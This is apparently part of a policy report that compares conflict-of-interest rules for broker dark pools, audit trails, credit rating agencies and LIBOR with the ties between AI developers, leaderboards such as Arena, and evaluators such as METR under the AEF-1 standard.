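A broker handling a fund's order can split it among several venues. If the broker owns a dark pool, sending the pieces there avoids another venue's fee, typically $0.50 to $1.50 per 1,000 shares, and makes the pool busier, which attracts more customers. The client may benefit too, because the broker may know more about the orders waiting in its own pool. It is therefore unclear whether clients lose.

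*Institutional Order Handling and Broker-Affiliated Trading Venues* (Anand, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) examined this with FINRA's records of 330 million institutional orders from October 2016, sent to 43 brokers and covering 273 stocks. The study ranked the brokers by how much they favoured their own pools and divided them into three groups.

| | Least use of own pools | Middle group | Most use of own pools |
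|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sent to the broker's own pool | 0% | 6.5% | 49.9% |
| Average share of an order that traded | 43.5% | 29.8% | 16.9% |
| Average cost if the rest trades at the closing price | 0.032% | 0.075% | 0.107% |

The last row uses a measure called implementation shortfall, which counts what a client loses when part of an order fails to trade. For a purchase, the cost per share is:

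cost = filled share × (price paid − starting price) + unfilled share × (closing price − starting price)

The filled share is the fraction of the order that the broker completes, and the unfilled share is the rest. Suppose a fund wants to buy 1,000 shares of stock at a starting price of $20.00, and the price rises to $20.05 by the close. One broker buys all 1,000 at $20.01, which costs the fund an extra $10. Another buys 300 at $20.00, and the fund has to buy the other 700 at the close for an extra $35. The second broker got a better price on the shares it bought but cost the fund $25 more overall.

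The three groups may have handled different kinds of orders, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the stock, order size and market conditions. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a broker's own pool went with an 11.6-point fall in the share of an order that traded and a rise of about $170 per million dollars in the cost measured at the closing price.

Clients who want to trade in dark pools might also choose brokers that own one, and orders in dark pools are less likely to trade, whoever owns the pool. The researchers therefore matched brokers that made heavy use of their own pools with brokers that sent a similar share of orders to alternative trading systems, but mostly to ones they did not own. The gap in how much of an order traded shrank to 5.6 percentage points. The extra cost was $113 to $195 per million dollars, depending on the price assumed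 for the unfilled shares, and the statistical evidence for the lower figure is weak. The heavy users appeared to get slightly better prices on the shares that traded.

Finally, the researchers compared 1.4 million pairs of orders at the same price and time, one in the broker's own pool and one in an unaffiliated pool. On average, 41% of the order in the broker's pool traded, compared with 50% of the order in the unaffiliated pool. The order in the unaffiliated pool traded first 53% of the time, and the order in the broker's pool traded first 42% of the time.

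These comparisons make it likely that some brokers' preference for their own pools harmed clients who needed to complete their orders. They do not prove that the brokers acted selfishly, because the records do not show clients' instructions, and some clients may have accepted worse trading in return for lower commissions or other services. Not every broker with a pool favoured it. In the 2021 version of the paper, Anand and colleagues found the same pattern in two added tests, one limited to orders where brokers had more discretion and the other using an outside restriction on brokers' choice of venue.

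The study supports rules that require disclosure of results as well as ownership. Knowing that a broker owns a dark pool would not have told a client whether the broker overused it. The brokers' habits were stable, with more than 80% staying in the same group in later weeks, so a client with good reports could have predicted which ones would serve it badly. The orders date from before Form ATS-N and the right to detailed reports, so the study cannot show whether those rules helped.

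### Audit trails and outside examinations

Exchanges and dark pools must keep records of their trading, and the SEC can examine them. One examination uncovered UBS's improper practices. But an inspection achieves little if the venue largely ignores it, as the New York exchange did after the SEC's warning in 1999.

One venue's records may also be too narrow. Pipeline's affiliate bought shares on other markets before selling them to customers in Pipeline's dark pool, so an examiner who saw only the dark pool's trades would have missed the purchases. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and FINRA to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks every order in US stocks and options, including any changes, until it is completed or cancelled. The immediate reason was that regulators had taken months to work out what happened in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged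 and recovered within minutes.

Combining records requires accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal would require most clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' records could disagree by up to a tenth of a second. Such records could show that an affiliate traded minutes before a customer, but could not establish a head start of a few thousandths of a second, like the one FTX gave Alameda. An examiner would need the venue's internal records to find that.

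The research on brokers' own dark pools relied on an earlier FINRA audit trail. Three of the four researchers were visiting economists at FINRA and the fourth worked there. Ordinary clients could not have done the same analysis, because they can't see other clients' orders.

### Are the rules worth their cost?

Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* says that the annual cost of the consolidated audit trail rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. That is more than the roughly $158 million that specialists took from customers over about five years, so the audit trail would be poor value if its only purpose were to catch specialists.

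Its defenders can reply that it covers every US stock and options market and helps regulators investigate all kinds of misconduct. It may also deter abuses, though nobody can say how many. Comparing its cost with a single past scandal therefore understates its value, but the comparison does show why the SEC must take cost seriously.

A conflict of interest in the audit trail itself may explain much of the overspending. The exchanges and FINRA controlled the budget, and a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 let them pass their entire share of the cost to brokers. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* explains that a federal appeals court struck down the plan in 2025, partly for this reason. Each exchange also has a vote on the committee that runs the audit trail, so a company that owns several exchanges gets several votes.

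The SEC approved a two-year replacement funding model in 2026. It splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC also let the system delete data older than three years and set a spending cap, among other changes. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) puts the main savings at $50 million to $70 million a year. But the specialist cases covered about five years of trading, so an investigator who started late would now find the earliest trades missing.

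Privacy is another objection. According to Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, the American Securities Association, an industry group, said in November 2026 that the database had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC had stopped collecting information that identifies individual investors earlier that year. This protects investors if someone steals the data, but investigators must now ask brokers to identify who placed a suspicious order.

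Form ATS-N is far cheaper. PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends ATS Trading Info Disclosure Rules* reports that SEC staff estimated the work at about 1,901 hours a year. Even if each venue needed that many hours, that would be roughly one full-time employee per venue. The form relies on customers to read it and act on it, whereas an audit trail can reveal misconduct that the operator has not disclosed.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running the consolidated audit trail itself and paying for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data as before. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, had all supported public funding. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the old arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns. Public funding would save SIFMA's members money, but the complaint is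 consistent with the court's ruling. It would also stop exchanges from controlling a budget that others fund, though the system would then depend on Congress to keep funding it. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027.

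## Do credit ratings and interest-rate benchmarks fit AI leaderboards better than exchanges do?

Credit rating agencies are a closer match than stock exchanges for leaderboards that sell tests to developers. LIBOR, an interest rate that banks once set by reporting their own borrowing costs, is the closest match for scores that developers report about themselves. Exchanges remain the best comparison when a developer owns a leaderboard or gets data from it that rivals can't see.

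### Trades and judgements

On an exchange, traders' orders set the price of a share, and the exchange gives no opinion of what the share is worth. A ranking venue, by contrast, publishes a judgement about quality, and a biased judgement can harm people who have never dealt with the venue.

Arena is a partial exception, since its ratings come from visitors' votes much as an exchange's prices come from traders' orders. But a visitor who votes carelessly loses nothing, unlike a trader who misjudges a share. Arena's staff also have some discretion over the ratings, and the operator of a composite index has even more.

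A credit rating is a published judgement too. When a company borrows money by selling bonds, a rating agency grades how likely the company is to repay, with AAA for the safest bonds. A higher grade lets the company borrow more cheaply. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Under an arrangement called issuer-pays, the company that sells the bonds (the issuer) pays for the rating, and investors read it free.

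Arena and Artificial Analysis, which sell developers private tests, have a milder version of the conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have when issuers pay for their ratings. They are like a rating agency that gives its ratings away and makes its money by selling issuers other services.

### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, but S&P waited until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap to test whether ratings depended on who paid for them. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so a change in the economy or in a company's finances should have affected both agencies' ratings.

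While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would probably have raised other ratings too.

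Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the higher ratings differently. He found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. One possible reason is that issuers tell an agency more when they have hired it, and an agency that knows more can rate less cautiously.

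Both accounts could be right, because ratings can become more accurate on average while still being too generous to the best customers. The same could happen on a leaderboard. Developers give Artificial Analysis early access to some models, which helps it test them promptly. But checking its average accuracy might not reveal leniency towards a few large customers.

Charging readers instead creates other conflicts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors who pay for ratings can bias them towards their own positions. A client who already owns a company's bonds, for example, would prefer a good rating. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. A ranking venue funded by business subscriptions might come under similar pressure if most of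 its subscribers had already committed to one developer's models.

### More competition, worse ratings

Competition might keep raters honest, since readers can abandon a bad one. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by studying the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

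Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share, and those ratings were less closely tied to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. In one test, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so the ratings there had probably become worse. If default had simply been harder to predict in those industries, the accounts should have predicted it less well too. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation could bring, so the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations.

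The finding may not apply everywhere. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that competition weakened any tendency to inflate ratings of governments' debt to win business. Errors also appear sooner on leaderboards than in bond ratings, because a rival can rerun many AI tests within days, while a bond may take years to default. Still, a developer that dislikes its rank on one venue can take its money to another, so having more venues would not necessarily make the rankings more reliable.

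### Rating shopping

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed how in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, using a mathematical model of a ratings market. Each agency privately gives the issuer an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, equal to the true value plus a random error. After seeing the estimates, the issuer decides which to publish. Investors take the published ratings at face value and don't account for any the issuer has hidden.

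Whether an issuer publishes all its ratings or only the highest depends on how hard the asset is to value. Suppose a bond is really worth $100 and two agencies estimate its value, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of ten cents. Publishing only the higher estimate would add about six cents on average. Publishing both makes investors more certain of the value, so they will pay more, and the issuer has little reason to hide either. If the standard deviation is $5, the higher estimate averages $102.82, and hiding the lower one becomes worthwhile. With a third agency, the highest estimate averages $104.23. More competition therefore inflates ratings further, and issuers have a reason to sell assets that are hard to value.

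Private testing on Arena can inflate scores in the same way, since the developer sees several honest results and then chooses which model to release. But an issuer takes one bond to several agencies, while a developer usually brings different variants to one venue, and the variant it chooses may really be better. New votes on Arena also correct scores that were high by luck. Developers' announcements are closer to what bond issuers do, because a developer can run one model on a dozen benchmarks and advertise only those on which the model did well.

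The inflation depends on investors not knowing how many estimates the issuer saw. If they knew, they could allow for the role of luck in the published rating. Willison's proposed footnote on the number of variants tested would let Arena's readers make the same adjustment.

### What rating agencies may not do

US law allows issuer-pays. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) reproduces, a registered agency may take issuers' money if it discloses the conflict and enforces written policies to manage it. But the rule also bans some conflicts outright. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an agency may not issue or maintain a rating if:

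- the customer that asked for it supplied at least 10% of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year;
- the agency, the analyst or the person who approves the rating directly owns securities of the rated company;
- the rated company is associated with the agency, or the analyst is one of its directors or officers;
- the agency advised the issuer on its structure, assets or liabilities;
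- someone who helps to decide ratings or write the methods discussed the fee;
- someone who does that work also takes part in sales or marketing;
- the analyst accepted gifts from the issuer, apart from small items worth up to $25 at ordinary business meetings.

The 10% limit lets an agency refuse any one customer without losing much of its income. Each agency must also send the SEC a list of its 20 largest issuers and subscribers, with the revenue from each. Nobody outside Arena knows whether any developer supplies more than 10% of Arena's revenue.

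The ban on advice prevents a credit rating agency from rating a bond it helped design. Arena's paid evaluations come close to such advice because they show a developer how users respond to a model that Arena may later rank. But Arena supplies the evidence and leaves any changes to the developer.

Keeping sales apart from analysis is harder in a small company. The SEC can exempt a small credit rating agency from the rule requiring this separation if the separation would be inappropriate for the agency's size and the exemption is in the public interest. A company as small as Artificial Analysis might have a reasonable case for a similar exemption.

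The European Union also restricts rating agencies' shareholders. Under rules it adopted in 2013, an agency may not issue a rating for a company if the same investor holds at least 10% of both. An investor with 5% of one agency generally may not own 5% of another. Some of Arena's investors also back AI developers, but Arena has not published the size of their stakes, so outsiders can't tell whether similar limits would affect any of these investors.

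In December 2009, the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 partly because of concern about rating shopping, according to Chapman's *Overview of Rule 17g-5*. The amended rule requires sellers of bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages, to give other rating agencies the same data they give the agency they hired, so that the others can publish a second opinion. An agency that looks at the data for ten or more bonds in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, which discourages agencies from collecting data without producing ratings.

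Under a separate rule, eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, agencies must state with each published rating who paid for it and whether the payer also bought other services in the past financial year. They must also publish their rating histories free of charge. But these requirements cover a preliminary rating only once an agency has published it, so if an issuer receives a discouraging private estimate and goes elsewhere, the estimate doesn't appear in these records, just as a developer's rejected variants don't appear on Arena's leaderboard.

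### LIBOR: banks reporting on themselves

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. In 2012, the Wheatley Review, an inquiry for the British government, said that contracts with a face value of at least $300 trillion were based on LIBOR. Each working day, a panel of banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow. LIBOR was the average of these rates after the highest and lowest quarters were removed.

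Leaving out extreme reports did not stop a bank from moving LIBOR. Suppose eight banks would honestly report rates from 2.00% to 2.07%, in steps of 0.01. The middle four average 2.035%. If the bank that should report 2.05% reports 1.95% instead, the calculation discards its figure as too low, but the middle four reports change and now average 2.025%. That drop would save a bank that owes interest at LIBOR on $10 billion $250,000 over three months.

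Martin Wheatley, who led the inquiry, described two reasons for banks to misreport in a speech reproduced in Actuarial Post's *Pushing the reset button on LIBOR*. The first was that traders' deals and bonuses depended on the rate. The second was that during the 2008 crisis, when nobody knew which banks were safe, a high borrowing cost suggested that other banks considered the bank risky. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, called the two kinds of misconduct "trader manipulation" and "lowballing". False reports were hard to disprove because banks had largely stopped making such loans to each other, so the reports relied increasingly on judgement.

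A developer that runs a benchmark itself and announces the score is much like a bank that reported a falsely low borrowing rate for an interest-rate benchmark. Each reports a figure about itself, gains if the figure looks good, and has some freedom in how to produce it, as OpenAI had with FrontierMath. The comparison is weaker on harm, because one bank's false report could change the interest on contracts around the world, while a developer's inflated score directly affects only its own model. Other people can also rerun the test if they have the questions and the same model.

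Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by running tests itself. Its office test is judged by the developers' models, which are a little like the panel of banks that had a stake in the LIBOR rates they helped set, except that nobody at the developers chooses the scores.

### The IOSCO principles

After the LIBOR scandal, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published 19 recommendations in *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). They distinguish the administrator, which runs a benchmark and is responsible for it, from the submitters that supply its data. The table lists the main recommendations on conflicts of interest.

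| Who | What IOSCO recommended |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Disclose conflicts, including those from its owners; publish the method; explain any use of judgement; don't tie staff pay to the benchmark's level |
| Oversight group | Challenge the administrator's decisions; if its owners create a conflict, be independent and include a balance of users and submitters |
| Submitters | Follow a published code of conduct; supply data every time the administrator calculates the benchmark |
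| Auditor | Check periodically that the administrator follows its own rules; come from outside if the conflicts are serious enough |

Requiring banks to submit data every time addresses what IOSCO called selective submissions, in which a bank might report only when it benefited from doing so. Developers do something similar when they announce only their best benchmark results. IOSCO also wanted benchmarks to be based on real transactions between independent parties wherever possible. AI leaderboards have no exact equivalent, but a third-party test of a model's public version has a similar advantage over a developer's own report.

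The principles are voluntary and flexible. A small administrator may explain why it can't separate its staff and what it does instead, but it should report publicly each year on how far it complies. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of principles for financial benchmarks* (2015) says IOSCO found a "significant market reaction". This suggests that administrators took notice, but not that their benchmarks became harder to manipulate. LIBOR was phased out. Its last panel of banks stopped reporting in June 2023, and most contracts moved to rates calculated from actual transactions.

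### Matching the comparisons to the ties

No single comparison covers every tie between a developer and a ranking venue.

| Tie or practice in AI | Closest comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A developer owns a venue | A trading venue with an affiliate | The owner gains a better rank instead of a better price |
| A developer gets prompts or questions that rivals don't | An affiliate with privileged data | The developer must train on the data to benefit, while a trader can use it at once |
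| Developers buy private tests | Issuers pay a rating agency | The public ranking is free to developers |
| A developer chooses which result or variant to publish | Rating shopping | The chosen variant may really be better |
| A developer runs a test and announces its own score | Banks' reports to LIBOR | Each score concerns one model |

Ownership rules are stricter for rating agencies than for exchanges. An exchange may list its own shares if outsiders check how it applies its rules, but a US rating agency may not rate a company associated with it. If that ban applied to AI, Google's Kaggle could not rank Gemini. This would avoid an obvious conflict, but a leaderboard without one of the leading models would be much less useful. The rules for exchanges that list themselves are therefore a better guide for a venue like Kaggle.

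### No licence and no captive readers

All three comparisons fail in one respect, because nobody licenses AI leaderboards or supervises how they rank models. The SEC must suspend or revoke a rating agency's registration if it finds that the agency broke the rules on conflicts of interest and that this affected a rating, but leaderboards have no registration to suspend or revoke.

LIBOR was somewhat like AI leaderboards in this respect. Out-Law, a news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the Wheatley Review as saying that in 2012 neither reporting to LIBOR nor running it was a regulated activity in Britain. Most members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, did not regulate benchmarks either. But regulators already supervised the banks' other business and had powers they could use against the banks. By February 2013, British and US authorities had fined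 three banks a total of more than $2.6 billion. Britain began to regulate LIBOR itself that April, according to its Financial Conduct Authority.

Many investors also have to rely on credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that many pension funds and money market funds may buy only bonds with good ratings, and that the ratings of the bonds an insurer owns affect how much capital it must hold. No comparable rule makes a company buy a highly ranked AI model. The closest equivalent is a prediction-market bet that pays out according to Arena's ranking, but the sums bet are tiny compared with the $300 trillion tied to LIBOR.

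Readers are free to stop using a leaderboard, which weakens the case for regulating leaderboards as strictly as rating agencies and should make their operators more careful of their reputations. Moody's, S&P and Fitch remained dominant after the mortgage bonds they had rated highly failed in 2008, partly because investors still needed their ratings. But Sadeghi and colleagues found in interviews that readers do not always abandon a ranking they distrust, and Arena kept attracting investors after the dispute over private testing.

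## What conflict-of-interest rules do AI evaluators follow today?

Most AI evaluators follow rules they wrote themselves. The most detailed shared standard, AEF-1, is meant for outside organisations that test AI systems, often for safety. It is voluntary, so ranking venues don't have to follow it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have focused on the dangers of powerful models and largely left leaderboards unregulated.

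### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that evaluate AI, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Evaluators can fill in a checklist at the end of AEF-1 and publish it with their findings.

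The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes the main conflict-of-interest tests in a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One bars the developer of the system being evaluated from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The others mostly require disclosure.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It sets further conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its senior staff. The table combines the two documents.

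| Subject | Condition | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer under test does not control the evaluator | AEF-1 |
| Equity | The evaluator discloses any stake that the developer's competitors hold in it | AEF-1 |
| Employment | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | AEF-1 |
| Other conflicts | The evaluator clearly discloses those relevant to the evaluation | AEF-1 |
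| Ownership | No leading AI developer owns or governs the evaluator | Letter |
| Payment | No payment depends on the findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with developers | Letter |
| Publication | The evaluator has full editorial control, and the developer can redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons | Letter |

The letter is stricter, but it covers only embedded evaluators and nobody enforces it. The forum says METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1.

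### Job offers and former employers

Bak-Coleman's first complaint is about the word "simultaneously" in AEF-1's checklist question on whether staff work for the developer. An evaluator who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually set a look-back period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

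His main example is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had a team inside the company for about eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. The team put in the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR recorded "No" under simultaneous employment.

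That answer was correct, and METR did not hide the talks, since Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures. The fault is that the employment question did not cover people who hope to work for a company, and they have an obvious reason not to annoy it. A reader who looked only at the employment answer would have missed that incentive.

He gives two examples involving past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. METR had announced that he came from OpenAI when it hired him, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention it. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credited him in its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

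Few people outside the developers know how the most advanced models are built and tested, so banning former employees would exclude much of the available expertise. Requiring them to disclose jobs they held in the past few years would take almost no effort and would fix most of this problem without excluding anyone.

### When a competitor owns part of the evaluator

AEF-1's control condition applies only to the developer being assessed. As Bak-Coleman points out, Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI without breaking this condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose Anthropic's stake.

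Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, may be a milder case. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman cautions that the announcements do not establish that Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI could easily have learned of the investment, since Goodfire had announced it 19 months earlier.

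Most of the ties between developers and evaluators create a risk of leniency, but this one could make an evaluator too harsh, because Anthropic might gain from a bad report on OpenAI. It could also give a rival's shareholder access to confidential information. On their medical guideline panels, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a competing drug's maker as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

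The September letter would rule out an embedded evaluator that any leading developer, including a competitor, owns or governs. But it sets no limit on minority stakes, so it would probably allow Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

This gap would matter even more on a leaderboard. A safety evaluation usually concerns one developer, so it makes some sense to treat that company differently from its competitors. A leaderboard scores competing developers together, so a developer with a stake in the venue could gain from its own higher score or a rival's lower one.

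### Relatives, friends and donors

Bak-Coleman illustrates several other gaps with an invented case. A man starts an AI company with his sister, and their father invests in it. The man gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job offer and any future evaluations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

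An honest evaluator might disclose them anyway, because AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. But people tend to overlook their own conflicts, so a checklist needs specific questions.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the donor problem by tracing the funding and staff of the forum's twelve members. He found a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charitable funder before co-founding Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman examined.

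These connections are less direct than a sale to a developer. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may never learn what an evaluator is working on, and neither post identifies a finding that a donor changed. Bak-Coleman argues that the structure matters even if everyone in it behaves well, because the public has to trust the result. He uses a test from METR's own policy, under which staff consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if a conflict were fully published.

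*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell from its general statement whether the people who assessed Anthropic had friends there.

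The only response Bak-Coleman reports from the forum's side is that people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 after his first post. He then criticised AEF-1 in his second post, published on 3 December. The forum had already conceded part of his case in its September letter, where it called its list of conditions incomplete and said that "far more work will be necessary".

### Does fear of losing access soften the findings?

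METR has criticised Anthropic without losing its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's risk report on AI that automates research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, for example, that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and its questions too broad to reveal much about the overall risk.

Five months later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team then published another partial disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

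This is good evidence that a critical report doesn't have to end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. It doesn't rule out that METR softened other criticisms, and another developer might react differently. Anthropic can also withdraw the access at any time, as Gyges stresses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

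According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers catch up. METR could still share its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

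These terms are better than the ones METR accepted for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have let OpenAI block some conclusions. But they appear to allow more redaction than the September letter, which would let developers redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Readers of the Anthropic assessment know that evidence is missing but must trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

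### Four evaluators' policies

METR's policy is the strictest of the four in the table on money, while the other three organisations all receive payments from developers.

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none, but uses substantial free computing | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say that it did |
| Epoch AI | Lists its contracts with developers, but not the prices | OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI can publish any model's score |
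| Artificial Analysis | Sells private tests, but says nobody pays to appear on the public site | Tests some models before release, then checks the public versions through unnamed accounts |
| MLCommons | Charges its members fees | Members help to govern the tests and agree on the rules together |

METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies, which closes an obvious way around its ban on company money. The rule does not exclude outside investors who own shares in a developer, and Bak-Coleman's criticism of donors concerns this gap.

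METR still depends on developers for access to their models, and it holds more of their secrets than a leaderboard usually does. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and limits the most sensitive to small groups of staff. METR designed this information barrier mainly to prevent accidental leaks rather than to separate commercial interests.

Epoch AI says it does not lobby or take positions on AI policy, so its results should not serve a political campaign. This helps reassure readers who suspect evaluators of exaggerating what AI can do, but it does not address Epoch AI's contracts with the companies it ranks.

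By testing models through anonymous accounts, Artificial Analysis can catch a developer that gave it a special version of a model, which no conflict-of-interest form could do. This testing would not show whether Artificial Analysis had chosen its tests to please a customer.

Developers have begun to set their own conditions for evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. No public body yet decides who is independent enough to evaluate a developer, which oddly leaves the decision to the company being evaluated.

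### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under the code, developers should test these models internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The main exceptions are when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, and when the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

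The second exception could become a loophole if the definition of a suitable evaluator stays vague. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. METR, an evaluator that such requirements might cover, already has a tie to the regulator because it advises the office under a paid contract.

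No US federal law requires independent evaluation of AI models. Anthropic and other developers have signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but this leaves each company to choose its own. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveyed state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans as of mid-September, and several more bills followed.

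*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on developers for income, but they might still hope to work for one later.

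People disagree about whether private evaluators should need a licence. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would not require one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). With licensing, a regulator could revoke the licence of an evaluator that hid a conflict of interest, as the SEC can revoke a credit rating agency's registration. Licensing could also shut out small research groups that can't afford the paperwork.

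The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. It objects that safety claims now rest on tests by developers or by assessors they have chosen. Tech Policy Press published a related plan for developers to pay into a common fund, so that an evaluator would have less to fear from any one company. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, would start the fund, so evaluators might still hesitate to publish a finding that the whole industry disliked.

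A legal requirement can also backfire. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a developer whose model caused harm might defend itself with a favourable report from a weak assessor.

### Do any of these rules reach leaderboards?

None of these rules or proposals is aimed at commercial leaderboards. The European code covers developers' duties to assess serious risks, and the three proposals in Congress cover dangerous models. Artificial Analysis would have to be independent enough to do an evaluation under the code if a developer hired it for one, but the rules still wouldn't cover its public index. General laws against false advertising still apply to what a venue says about itself.

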